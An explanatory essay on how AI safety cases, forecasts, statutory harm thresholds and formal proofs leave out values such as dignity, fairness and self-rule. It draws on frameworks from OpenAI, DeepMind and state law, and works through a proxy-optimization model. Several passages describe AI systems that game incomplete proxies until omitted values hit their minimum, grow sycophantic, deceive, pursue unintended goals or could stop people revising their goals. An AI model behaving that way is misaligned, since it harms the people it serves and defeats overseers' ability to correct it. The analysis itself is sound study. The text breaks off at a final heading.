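# How AI forecasts and safety cases treat human values that have no agreed measure

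## Forecasts, safety cases and values without a number

People use forecasts and safety cases to decide what to do about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A forecast is a stated probability, date or scenario for a future event or outcome. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Both deal mostly with deaths, money, years of life and probabilities, which have units that nearly everyone accepts. Dignity, self-rule, fairness, meaning and democratic control are unquantified values, which people care about but have no agreed way to measure.

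An analyst can leave an unquantified value out, turn it into a number, rank it, argue about it in words, or let it limit the decision without quantifying it. The choice can change the conclusion. Safety engineers, lawyers, economists, statisticians and forecasters have each worked on some of these treatments, but no single field studies them all.

### What the two kinds of analysis deliver

A forecaster might give a 20 per cent chance that, by 2030, an AI system helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. The forecast isn't tied to a particular decision, and nobody has to approve it before a product goes on sale. A minister, a company's board and a charitable foundation can each respond to it differently, partly because forecasters usually estimate how likely an event is but not how bad it would be.

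A safety case is written to inform a particular decision, usually whether to build, release or license a system. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe how this could work for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. The system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Forecasts can serve as evidence. For example, a developer who wants to show that a model will stay harmless for a year needs a forecast of how much more capability users will learn to get out of it.

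Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator would set a goal, and the operator, who knew the plant best, would argue that the plant met it. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted them after accidents of their own. The effectiveness of safety cases is less certain than their spread suggests. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them on face validity, and Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do.

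AI companies have only begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, described them as an aspiration that the company was still building towards. Under its guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a developer trains a model by reward, and not the model's later use, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The people who judge whether an OpenAI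 model is safe enough therefore belong to the organisation that built it, and their sense of what counts as harm shapes the judgement.

### The parts of a safety case

At the top of a safety case stands a claim about the outcome. Under it come sub-claims which, if they are all true, add up to the top claim, and under each sub-claim comes evidence. The context is the setting in which the argument holds. The assumptions are whatever the author takes as given. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a current model that shortens to three lines:

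1. Top claim, with its context: offered online to anyone with a free account, the model has less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
2. Sub-claim, with its assumption: the model crosses none of the red lines that experts have drawn for dangerous capabilities, assuming that a year of better prompting and tools adds no more than the safety margin allows.
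3. Evidence: test results, reports from outside specialists who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of later gains in capability.

They mean this as an illustration and do not claim such a case would be sufficient. Terms vary between authors. Buhl and colleagues use the terms objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, while *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses claims, arguments and evidence. Engineers often diagram the structure in Goal Structuring Notation.

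The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to skip. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, fault one early AI example for going straight from a claim to the evidence without explaining why the evidence bears on the claim. They also object to cases that begin only when a model is ready for release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and passing its tests is one step among many. The same is true of values, because by the time a model reaches release, its developers have already settled much of what it will and will not do to people.

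### Risk, and where values enter it

The top claim in the example is a claim about risk. Feakins and colleagues take their definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51: risk is the probability that a harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* web text, has nearly the same wording. Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, as distinct from how likely it is. Neither definition fixes how to combine the two, but the usual choice is to multiply:

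risk = probability × severity

An event that kills exactly 1,000 people and has a probability of 1 in 10 million per year causes 0.0001 expected deaths per year, or one death every 10,000 years on average.

Evidence can narrow down the probability, but for severity someone has to decide what counts as harm and how much each harm counts. An AI system could flood a government's public consultations with invented letters until officials stop reading any of them, without causing a single death. If severity is a count of deaths, both the severity and the risk are zero, even if the flood is certain to happen. Buhl and colleagues count serious disruption of the social and political order as a catastrophe, alongside loss of life and financial damage, but the objective in their sketch mentions only deaths.

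Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe can seem infinite, in which case even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk. Multiplying probability by severity then no longer distinguishes a careful release from a reckless one. The British regulatory principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the problem. Whoever owns the risk must keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. That rule is workable, but applying "grossly disproportionate" still requires a judgement about what the improvement is worth.

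It is unsettled who should make such judgements. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical and environmental harm, and increasingly with some psychological harm, but Feakins and colleagues treat who decides which hazards to include as an open question. Lawyers face a similar problem. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* notes that the word "risk" implies a quantity, but that the AI Act also refers to risks to fundamental rights, which brings in a qualitative view.

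### Why a value may lack a number

There are at least five reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a number is missing because nobody has done the work of measuring. Feakins and colleagues mention that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them, could cause psychological harm. A developer could measure that harm for a particular model by giving half of its users a less flattering version and comparing how the two groups fare after six months.

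Harm to other values can be counted but has no market price. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant exposes 40,000 patient records. That count is exact, but patients do not trade the confidentiality of their diagnoses on any ordinary market, so an analyst has no price to look up when comparing the leak with the money the assistant saves.

Two values are harder to weigh against each other when they share no common scale. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Habli and colleagues discuss an AI system that supports the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. In a hypothetical case, more patients survive when doctors follow the system without asking patients or their families what they want. A researcher could count the survivors and the people who lost their say, but those counts would not establish how many survivors make up for one patient losing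 their say. Some people would deny that the question has an answer.

People may also disagree about how much a value matters. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that AI development must preserve human agency and control. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Someone with a disease that a more capable system might cure could well give that control less weight. Both sides could express their weightings as numbers, but there would be no agreed procedure for choosing between them.

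A value may also be left out because nobody thought of it. A company that plans to retire an old chatbot might list the servers it frees and the subscriptions it loses, but never ask about the people who talk to that chatbot every evening for company. Asking different people what belongs on the list might help prevent this, but measuring the listed items better would not.

Several of these reasons can apply to the same value. For example, people disagree about whether fairness in a hiring tool means equal hiring rates or equal error rates, and even if they agreed, fairness would still have no price.

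### How statisticians handle a nuisance parameter

A nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that statisticians do not want to study but that affects the answer they do want. Cousins and Wasserman (2024), in *PHYSTAT Informal Review*, use an example from astronomy and particle physics. An astronomer points a telescope at a possible source and counts events, some from the source and some from the background. She wants to know the strength of the source, *s*, but cannot work it out without allowing for the background, *b*, so *b* is a nuisance parameter.

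She has two standard ways to get rid of *b*. She can fix it: for each candidate value of *s*, she plugs in the value of *b* that fits the data best. Or she can average over it, with more weight on the more plausible values. If L(*s*, *b*) stands for how well a pair of values fits the data, and π(*b*) for the weights, the two methods are:

fixing: L(*s*) = the maximum of L(*s*, *b*) over all *b*

averaging: L(*s*) = ∫ L(*s*, *b*) π(*b*) d*b*

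For example, suppose she counts 10 events and the background *b* is equally likely to be 4 or 8. If she fixes *b* at the value that fits best for each source strength, strengths of 2 and 6 fit equally well, since 2 + 8 and 6 + 4 both make 10. Each has a likelihood of 0.125 under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random counts. If she averages over the two backgrounds instead, strength 2 gets 0.083 and strength 6 gets 0.096. Averaging breaks the tie because it also includes the background value that fits less well.

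*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) links fixing with the frequentist school of statistics and averaging with the Bayesian one. According to *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010), averaging has the advantage of carrying the uncertainty about the nuisance parameter into the result, which plugging in a single value does not do. In his half of the review by Cousins and Wasserman, the physicist Robert Cousins supports computing and reporting both answers. If they agree, the treatment of *b* probably does not matter much, but it is less clear what to conclude if they disagree. Cousins and Wasserman also caution that neither method may be useful when there are very many nuisance parameters, which is relevant when an analysis leaves out a dozen values at once.

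### When an analyst may drop a value

The same kind of check works for unquantified values. An analyst may drop a value only if the decision is the same across the value's whole plausible range.

Suppose option A scores 100 on everything measurable, and option B scores 90 plus an unmeasured value *v*. B is better if *v* is above 10.

| Plausible range of *v* | Total for B | Better option | May the analyst drop *v*? |
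|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90 to 95 | A throughout | Yes |
| 0 to 30 | 90 to 120 | A if *v* is below 10, B if it is above | No |
| 12 to 30 | 102 to 120 | B throughout | No |

In the last row, the decision is the same across the whole range, so nobody has to find out exactly how large *v* is. But dropping *v* sets it to zero, and at zero A wins. An analysis can drop *v* only if the decision at zero matches the decision across the range.

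Fixing *v* or averaging over it does not solve the analyst's problem when *v* could be anything from 0 to 30. If she fixes *v* at the midpoint, 15, B wins by 105 to 100, and an average that weights every value equally gives the same result. If she instead puts 80 per cent of the weight on values from 0 to 10 and the rest on values from 10 to 30, spread evenly within each band, the average falls to 8 and A wins by 100 to 98. The result depends on her choice of weights, which is as much a judgement about *v* as a direct estimate would have been.

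"Nuisance" is only an analogy here, and neither AI forecasters nor safety engineers have adopted it as a term for values. The analogy is imperfect because the astronomer's background has a true value, which she could estimate more closely by observing for longer, while dignity may have no true value to estimate. People also care about dignity and fairness for their own sake, whereas the astronomer need not care about the background.

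The test also needs a plausible range for *v*. For a harm that nobody has measured, a pilot study may supply one. Where people disagree, the span of their answers is a reasonable start. If the values are incommensurable, the analyst cannot add *v* to 90 and may have to accept an incomplete ranking of the options. The test will not be run at all for a value that nobody thought of. Even when a range is easy to find, a developer who prefers option A has a reason to set its top at 9 rather than 11. A safety case should therefore list the range among its assumptions, where a reviewer can ask who chose it and on what evidence.

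## How values are left out

When an analysis leaves out dignity or self-rule, it is usually because someone wrote a definition for a practical reason and the definition doesn't cover them. Analysts rarely decide to ignore these values. In AI, this happens when a legislature or company sets a harm threshold, when a developer writes the top claim of a safety case, when an engineer writes the specification for a mathematical proof, and when a forecaster decides which event will settle a question.

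### Deaths and dollars

A harm threshold is the level of harm, often measured in deaths or dollars, at which a rule or framework begins to apply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", so the definition determines what they have to write about. The act defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

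The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set a similar threshold of 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The definition includes no other rights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

The words "single incident" exclude even many deaths. If a companion chatbot contributed to one user's suicide every week, 104 people would die in two years, about twice California's threshold, but no incident would have killed more than one person.

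OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company decides whether a model needs extra safeguards before release, sets a much higher threshold. It defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The human half of the definition was looser in the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, where it was "severe harm or death of many individuals". Someone could have argued that a campaign of mass deception met that definition, but it is harder to argue that such a campaign meets the current one.

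OpenAI may change the 2025 wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was revising the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability, and linked to the 2025 announcement.

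OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), sets a lower threshold. It is meant to show how the company complies with the California act and with European rules. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident. An accident that killed 400 people and cost $5 billion would be well above this threshold but well below the one in OpenAI's other document.

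| Source of the definition | People | Money | What else counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Nothing |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Nothing |
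| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | Other foreseeable and material risks of severe harm |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | Tens of thousands dead | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic or environmental | Serious disruption of the social and political order |

Even the columns with units contain judgements. California's legislature put 50 people and $1 billion side by side as equally good reasons for concern, which implies a rate of $20 million a person. If OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" stand for 2,000 people and $200 billion, its rate is $100 million a person. The drafters may not have intended any exchange rate, but they had to choose numbers that evidence alone didn't determine. They could have made a similar choice about, say, the number of voters a model deceives.

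The statutes are less open than OpenAI about the harms that fall below their thresholds. A reader of SB 53 has to infer the omissions from its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI states in a footnote that many of the risks it works on involve lesser harms, which it deals with elsewhere, and that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

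### Where manipulation counts

Persuasion is the clearest case of a value being dropped from a list. OpenAI tracked it in its Preparedness Framework alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks until April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described the change as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) called the revision a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most.

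In the framework itself, OpenAI argues that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of whole systems or societies, and that persuasion does not fit its criteria, which concern severe harm in the sense above. It said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, a public guide to how its models should behave, through a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of influence operations. OpenAI thus removed manipulation from the process that can delay a release, without declaring it harmless.

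A capability has to pass five tests to stay in that process. It must have a plausible path to severe harm, OpenAI must be able to measure it, the harm must be severe, the harm must be new compared with what was possible with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not go through these tests for persuasion. A slow change in what a population believes could fail several of them, since it may not injure anyone, propaganda is old, and the damage builds up over years.

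Persuasion is hard to measure, but that can't fully explain why OpenAI left it out. The company admits that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons capabilities outside a classified setting, yet it put them on a separate list of research categories, for which it commits to developing better measurements. It chose not to do the same for persuasion.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of the company's policy, whose new risk domains include harmful manipulation. This domain covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. But the manipulation must also plausibly lead to additional harm on a severe scale, so it is unclear whether a campaign that changed millions of votes and did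 no further damage would qualify.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories must also look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include privacy, discrimination, democratic processes and the concentration of power, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count.

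Because of that code, OpenAI's documents cover manipulation again. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes. It estimates probability and severity for the other three risks, but is still working out an approach for manipulation. It also sets out no capability tiers for manipulation, while it sets out three for loss of control, although it calls most of that work exploratory too.

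OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before release. This has some merit, because an influence operation depends on its audience, its timing and the network of accounts that spreads it, all of which are missing from a laboratory test. But what the company learns after release comes too late to inform the decision to release. Manipulation is now on the list, but OpenAI has still not stated there how much manipulation would be unacceptable.

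Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, think the problem is that companies sort risks by capability. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that companies' lists leave out slow effects, such as the decay of democratic norms and large-scale discrimination, and that this also sidelines the industry's responsibility for them. Their own first draft, in November 2024, took a similar approach and treated only malicious uses of particular capabilities as intolerable. They widened it after workshops and outside comments. The later version adds human rights, inequality and an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", but leaves out environmental damage, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

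Raman and colleagues' wider definition shows that a drafter can name these harms, but not that anyone could tell when the line had been crossed. They suggest adding qualitative assessment to the numbers and having a range of affected groups set the thresholds together, but they do not draw red lines of their own. Two groups could easily disagree about whether a change in social norms was unwelcome.

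### The top claim of a safety case

A safety case is only as broad as its top claim. If that claim is about mass death, a reviewer's finding that the model shifts its users' votes does not count against the case.

In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the top claim concerns only events that kill at least 1,000 people. A system that caused one accident a year, each killing 900 people, and never anything larger would satisfy the claim, while a system that just fails it may cause only 0.0001 expected deaths a year. Nobody would release the first system, but the example shows that a cut-off gives no weight to harms below it, which always include harms that aren't counted in deaths.

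Buhl and colleagues say they focus on catastrophic risk because the companies' own frameworks do, and they add that safety cases could address other risks. They also argue that a developer must show that it followed its framework and explain why following it keeps risk acceptable, including why it set the thresholds where it did. A developer that took this requirement seriously would have to justify leaving out manipulation, in writing, to a reviewer.

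Other published cases are about as narrow. A 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, which set the pattern for much of this work, defines catastrophe as large-scale devastation, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A later template deals only with cyberattacks. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they exclude harm from ordinary use of the finished model, however broadly a reviewer defines "harm".

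Feakins and colleagues challenge all of this work. They list 13 documents from AI companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and other researchers, and point out that none of the research has been through formal peer review. Advocates recommend safety cases for AI because nuclear plants and aircraft have them. Feakins and colleagues mainly argue that this is a good reason only if the AI versions use the methods that made safety cases valuable in those industries. A developer that only tests a finished model and writes up what it finds is not using those methods. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

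One of the missing methods is directly relevant to values. Safety engineers list hazards before they estimate how likely and how severe each one is. A developer that starts from a catastrophic top claim has judged severity before anyone has listed the hazards. Feakins and colleagues show how odd this is using the example of a model that has learned a goal its developers did not intend. They ask whether such a fault becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars or someone can foresee a certain number of deaths.

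Engineers in the older industries also keep a hazard log and record the risk that remains after each fix. Feakins and colleagues work through an example with chemical and biological weapons. A model picks up dangerous knowledge from its training text, which is too large to clean completely. The developer trains the model on human ratings so that it refuses dangerous requests, then adds another safeguard because the ratings are imperfect. Training on ratings can also make the model more sycophantic, and the "risk owner" may decide to accept that. The record then includes a harm far below any catastrophic threshold and the name of the person who accepted it. The weakness is that the risk owner would probably work for the developer and would be accepting a harm to its users.

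Feakins and colleagues' criticism is stronger than the alternative they offer. The top claim in their own example is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and the two hazards beneath it, which they say are two of many, are a deceptive model and weapons of mass destruction. Their method could include fairness or self-rule, but the example doesn't show how. Habli and colleagues object more directly to safety cases that consider only dangerous capabilities.

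### What a proof covers

Some researchers would like to replace much of the argument in a safety case with mathematics. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In its probabilistic form the result looks like this:

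P(the system violates *S*, given world model *W*) ≤ ε

*S* is the specification and ε is a small number, such as one in a million. The proof covers only what is in *S*.

Suppose an AI system manages a city's electricity. The specification requires it to keep the voltage within a safe range and never to leave a hospital without power for more than ten seconds, and the verifier proves that it will do both. The system may still cut off the same poor district every time supply runs short, because nobody wrote a rule against that. An engineer could add a rule that no district bear more than its fair share of the cuts, but she would then have to define a fair share. It might be equal hours without power for every household, or fewer hours for households with someone on a ventilator, and a proof that the system meets the rule would be equally valid under either definition.

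Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to write, and discuss several methods, including writing them by hand and learning them from human judgements. In their account, a specification only has to identify unacceptable effects, which is more manageable than describing everything people want. But somebody still has to decide which effects are unacceptable, and a specification learned from human judgements will reflect the views of the people who supplied them.

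The most visible follow-up is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for ARIA, a British government research agency. It set out to apply the approach to particular uses, such as running electricity networks, where engineers already agree on much of what safe operation means. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal proof will work for general-purpose models, because people have long questioned whether it is practical even for much simpler software. If they are right, proofs will be more available for uses where few values are relevant than for a chatbot that discusses religion, divorce and elections with millions of people.

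The alternative is to rely on the model's own understanding of what people care about. OpenAI might use a claim of "value alignment" to show that a powerful model is under control, meaning that the model consistently applies human values in new situations without instructions. This could cover values that nobody has written down. But there is no specification to prove the claim against, and OpenAI's framework uses it to prevent severe harm. A model could fully serve that purpose while treating people unfairly in ways that cause no physical harm.

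An omitted value is easier to find in a specification than in most other documents, because a specification lists everything that counts. Readers are also more likely to overlook the omission, because "proved safe" sounds complete.

### What settles a forecasting question

Forecasters have a different reason for narrowing things down, which is that they want to be scored. A common measure is the Brier score:

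score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. If people cannot agree whether the event happened, *o* has no value and the forecast cannot be scored. Forecasting questions therefore come with resolution criteria, rules written in advance about what will count as a yes.

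The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive within five years. The median answer was about 2 per cent among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, and 12 per cent among AI experts.

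A judge could apply that criterion with little argument. With 8 billion people alive, more than 800 million would have to die. But suppose AI systems took control of every government, permanently, and kept everyone fed and healthy. The question would resolve as no. A companion question on extinction, which counted a fall below 5,000 survivors as a yes, would give the same answer. The chance of a disaster in the wider sense has at least two parts:

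P(disaster) = P(mass death) + P(lasting loss of self-rule without mass death)

The tournament question covers the first part. This is clear from the definition the organisers published, but people tend to quote the percentage without the definition.

A forecaster who wants to ask about self-rule needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks experts to rate countries' elections, courts and civil liberties, and combines the ratings into an index of liberal democracy. A forecasting question could ask whether a country's score will fall below 0.5 by 2035. A cancelled election would lower the score, but the score might not fall if a government held every election on time while its ministers approved whatever an AI system recommended because they no longer understood the subject well enough to object.

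Questions about meaning are harder still, because the standards people judge their lives by may change. A forecaster could predict the average answer to a 2035 survey asking people whether their lives feel meaningful, but a population that had forgotten an older kind of work or friendship would not report missing it.

Forecasts can be scored without an observable event. Under reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for some distant questions, forecasters earn credit for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. In principle, this would allow a question such as "Will people in 2100 govern themselves?" But it rewards agreement, so if the whole group misreads "govern themselves" in the same way, they all still score well.

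### The case for a narrow scope

One serious defence of drawing these lines is that a narrow claim can be checked. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies committed to setting risk thresholds, and Raman and colleagues quote the condition that it should be possible to assess whether anyone has breached them. Reviewers who disagree about much else can agree that 50 people have died. If a company promised instead to respect human dignity, it could argue that almost any release kept the promise.

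Deaths are easier to measure than manipulation, but the probability of a catastrophe is hard to measure even when the harm is counted in deaths. To show by observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a catastrophe has less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without one. In practice, reviewers rely on tests, expert opinion and argument, as they would have to for manipulation. The gap between deaths and unquantified values is therefore smaller than the precise wording of the thresholds suggests.

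Catastrophic harms may also deserve to come first. A safety team has limited time, and people who die cannot contest its decision later. A board given a list of 60 concerns may spend only five minutes on the one about a pandemic. These are good reasons to address catastrophic harms first, but they justify leaving a value out altogether only if the severity of the harms has been compared. OpenAI may be right that persuasion is less severe than a biological attack, but a scale that counts only deaths, injuries and dollars cannot establish this, because it would also rank the permanent end of free elections as less severe.

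Finally, a rule about catastrophes need not cover everything, because other rules exist. SB 53 leaves the laws on discrimination, privacy and fraud in place. This defence is the easiest to test, because a developer can name the other rule and a reviewer can look it up. It works well for a hiring tool that rejects women, since courts enforce anti-discrimination law with penalties, but less well for slow harms with no obvious victim, such as a public that stops making its own decisions.

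For persuasion and self-rule, OpenAI points to its Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised that document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Under that value, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI has therefore publicly stated the value that its harm threshold omits. It also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. OpenAI cannot deploy a model that falls short of the Preparedness Framework's requirements on biological weapons until it adds safeguards, but the models that fall short on human agency are already in use.

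## What goes wrong when values are left out

Leaving a value out of an analysis does harm when people work hard to improve what the analysis measures, and the omitted value depends on the same money, time or attention. The omission is harmless if acting on the analysis takes nothing away from that value. For example, a company that picks the cheaper of two equally secure data centres doesn't endanger its users' privacy, even if its comparison leaves privacy out.

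### A robot with an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this mathematically. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but tells a robot, which stands for any AI agent, about only *J* of them. True utility, U, is how good the world is for the person, and it rises with every attribute. Proxy utility, Ũ, is the score the robot tries to raise, and it depends only on the attributes the person mentioned:

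true utility = U(*s*₁, …, *s*_L)

proxy utility = Ũ(*s*₁, …, *s*_J), where *J* < *L*

resource limit: C(*s*₁, …, *s*_L) ≤ 0

C is a cost function that also rises with every attribute, so once the robot has used up any slack, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot raises the proxy as far as the limit allows.

Suppose 10 units of resource are divided between two attributes, *a* and *b*. True utility is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The proxy includes only *a*.

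| Stage | *a* | *b* | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 4 units unused | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.41 |
| The robot has spent the unused units | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| It has taken half of *b* | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| It has taken all of *b* | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the robot helps by putting idle resources to use. Once those are used up, it can raise *a* only by taking from *b*. The proxy keeps rising while true utility falls, and the person ends up worse off than at the start.

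Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute *b* slightly, use the freed resource to raise *a*, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The damage can come late. In the example, true utility doesn't drop below its starting level until *a* passes about 9.93. Someone who checked only whether people were still better off than before would see no problem until the robot had almost finished.

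Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum does not always reduce overall utility. If the example had started at *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, with a utility of 2, ending at 3.16 would still be an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore identify two conditions under which a loss is certain.

One condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact, which here means bounded. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to make this condition hold. It would fail if true utility were *a* + *b*, because a unit of *a* would always make up for a lost unit of *b*. A robot that turned all of *b* into *a* would then do no harm.

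The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If a law kept *b* from going below 3, the robot would stop at *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, with a utility of 4.38, well above the starting utility.

When both conditions hold, then for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that the robot ends at or below that level. The table shows the direction of this effect but not its full size, because *b* stops at zero and utility stops at 3.16. The theorem applies to every incomplete proxy, including one that omits a single attribute out of a hundred.

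Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares must sum to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the easiest to measure, and weights them equally, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimizing each pair eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

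### What the remedies demand

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove works requires the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the two-attribute example, it would use the idle units, reach *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, and stop. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain. But the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it, and the researchers expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

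Alternatively, the person can keep revising the goal. This achieves nothing against a robot that might destroy a great deal of *b* for a tiny gain in *a*, because the only safe instruction is then to switch it off at once. So they assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise a listed one. They also define an attribute's sensitivity, which is how much true utility a little more resource would buy if the robot spent it on that attribute:

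sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂U/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂*s*ᵢ)

True utility rises at each step if the person always lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the robot moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. At the start of the example, the sensitivities are 0.35 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, so the person should make *a* the goal. When *a* reaches 6 and *b* is 4, the sensitivities are 0.20 and 0.25, and the person should switch the goal to *b*. The sensitivities are equal when *a* and *b* are both 5, where utility peaks at 4.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the remedies leads to the best possible state, if the robot trades only between the most and least sensitive attributes and leaves the rest unchanged.

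These results are encouraging, but they assume that the person can observe the omitted attributes and knows which matter most at the margin. For dignity or self-rule, much of that is in dispute. The person must also remain able to change the goal, which a capable system might prevent.

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues reported a similar rise and fall with language models. They used a large model's ratings in place of people's true preferences, trained smaller models to imitate those ratings, and optimised answers to score well with the smaller models. The large model's ratings of the answers improved at first and then declined.

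A proxy can also fail by including too much. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward, *M*, for reaching its real goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives *M*/20 for being in an intermediate state on the way, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there forever. A safety team that got credit for every test it ran, as well as for a safe model, might likewise keep testing and never fix anything.

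### When a safety case acts like an optimiser

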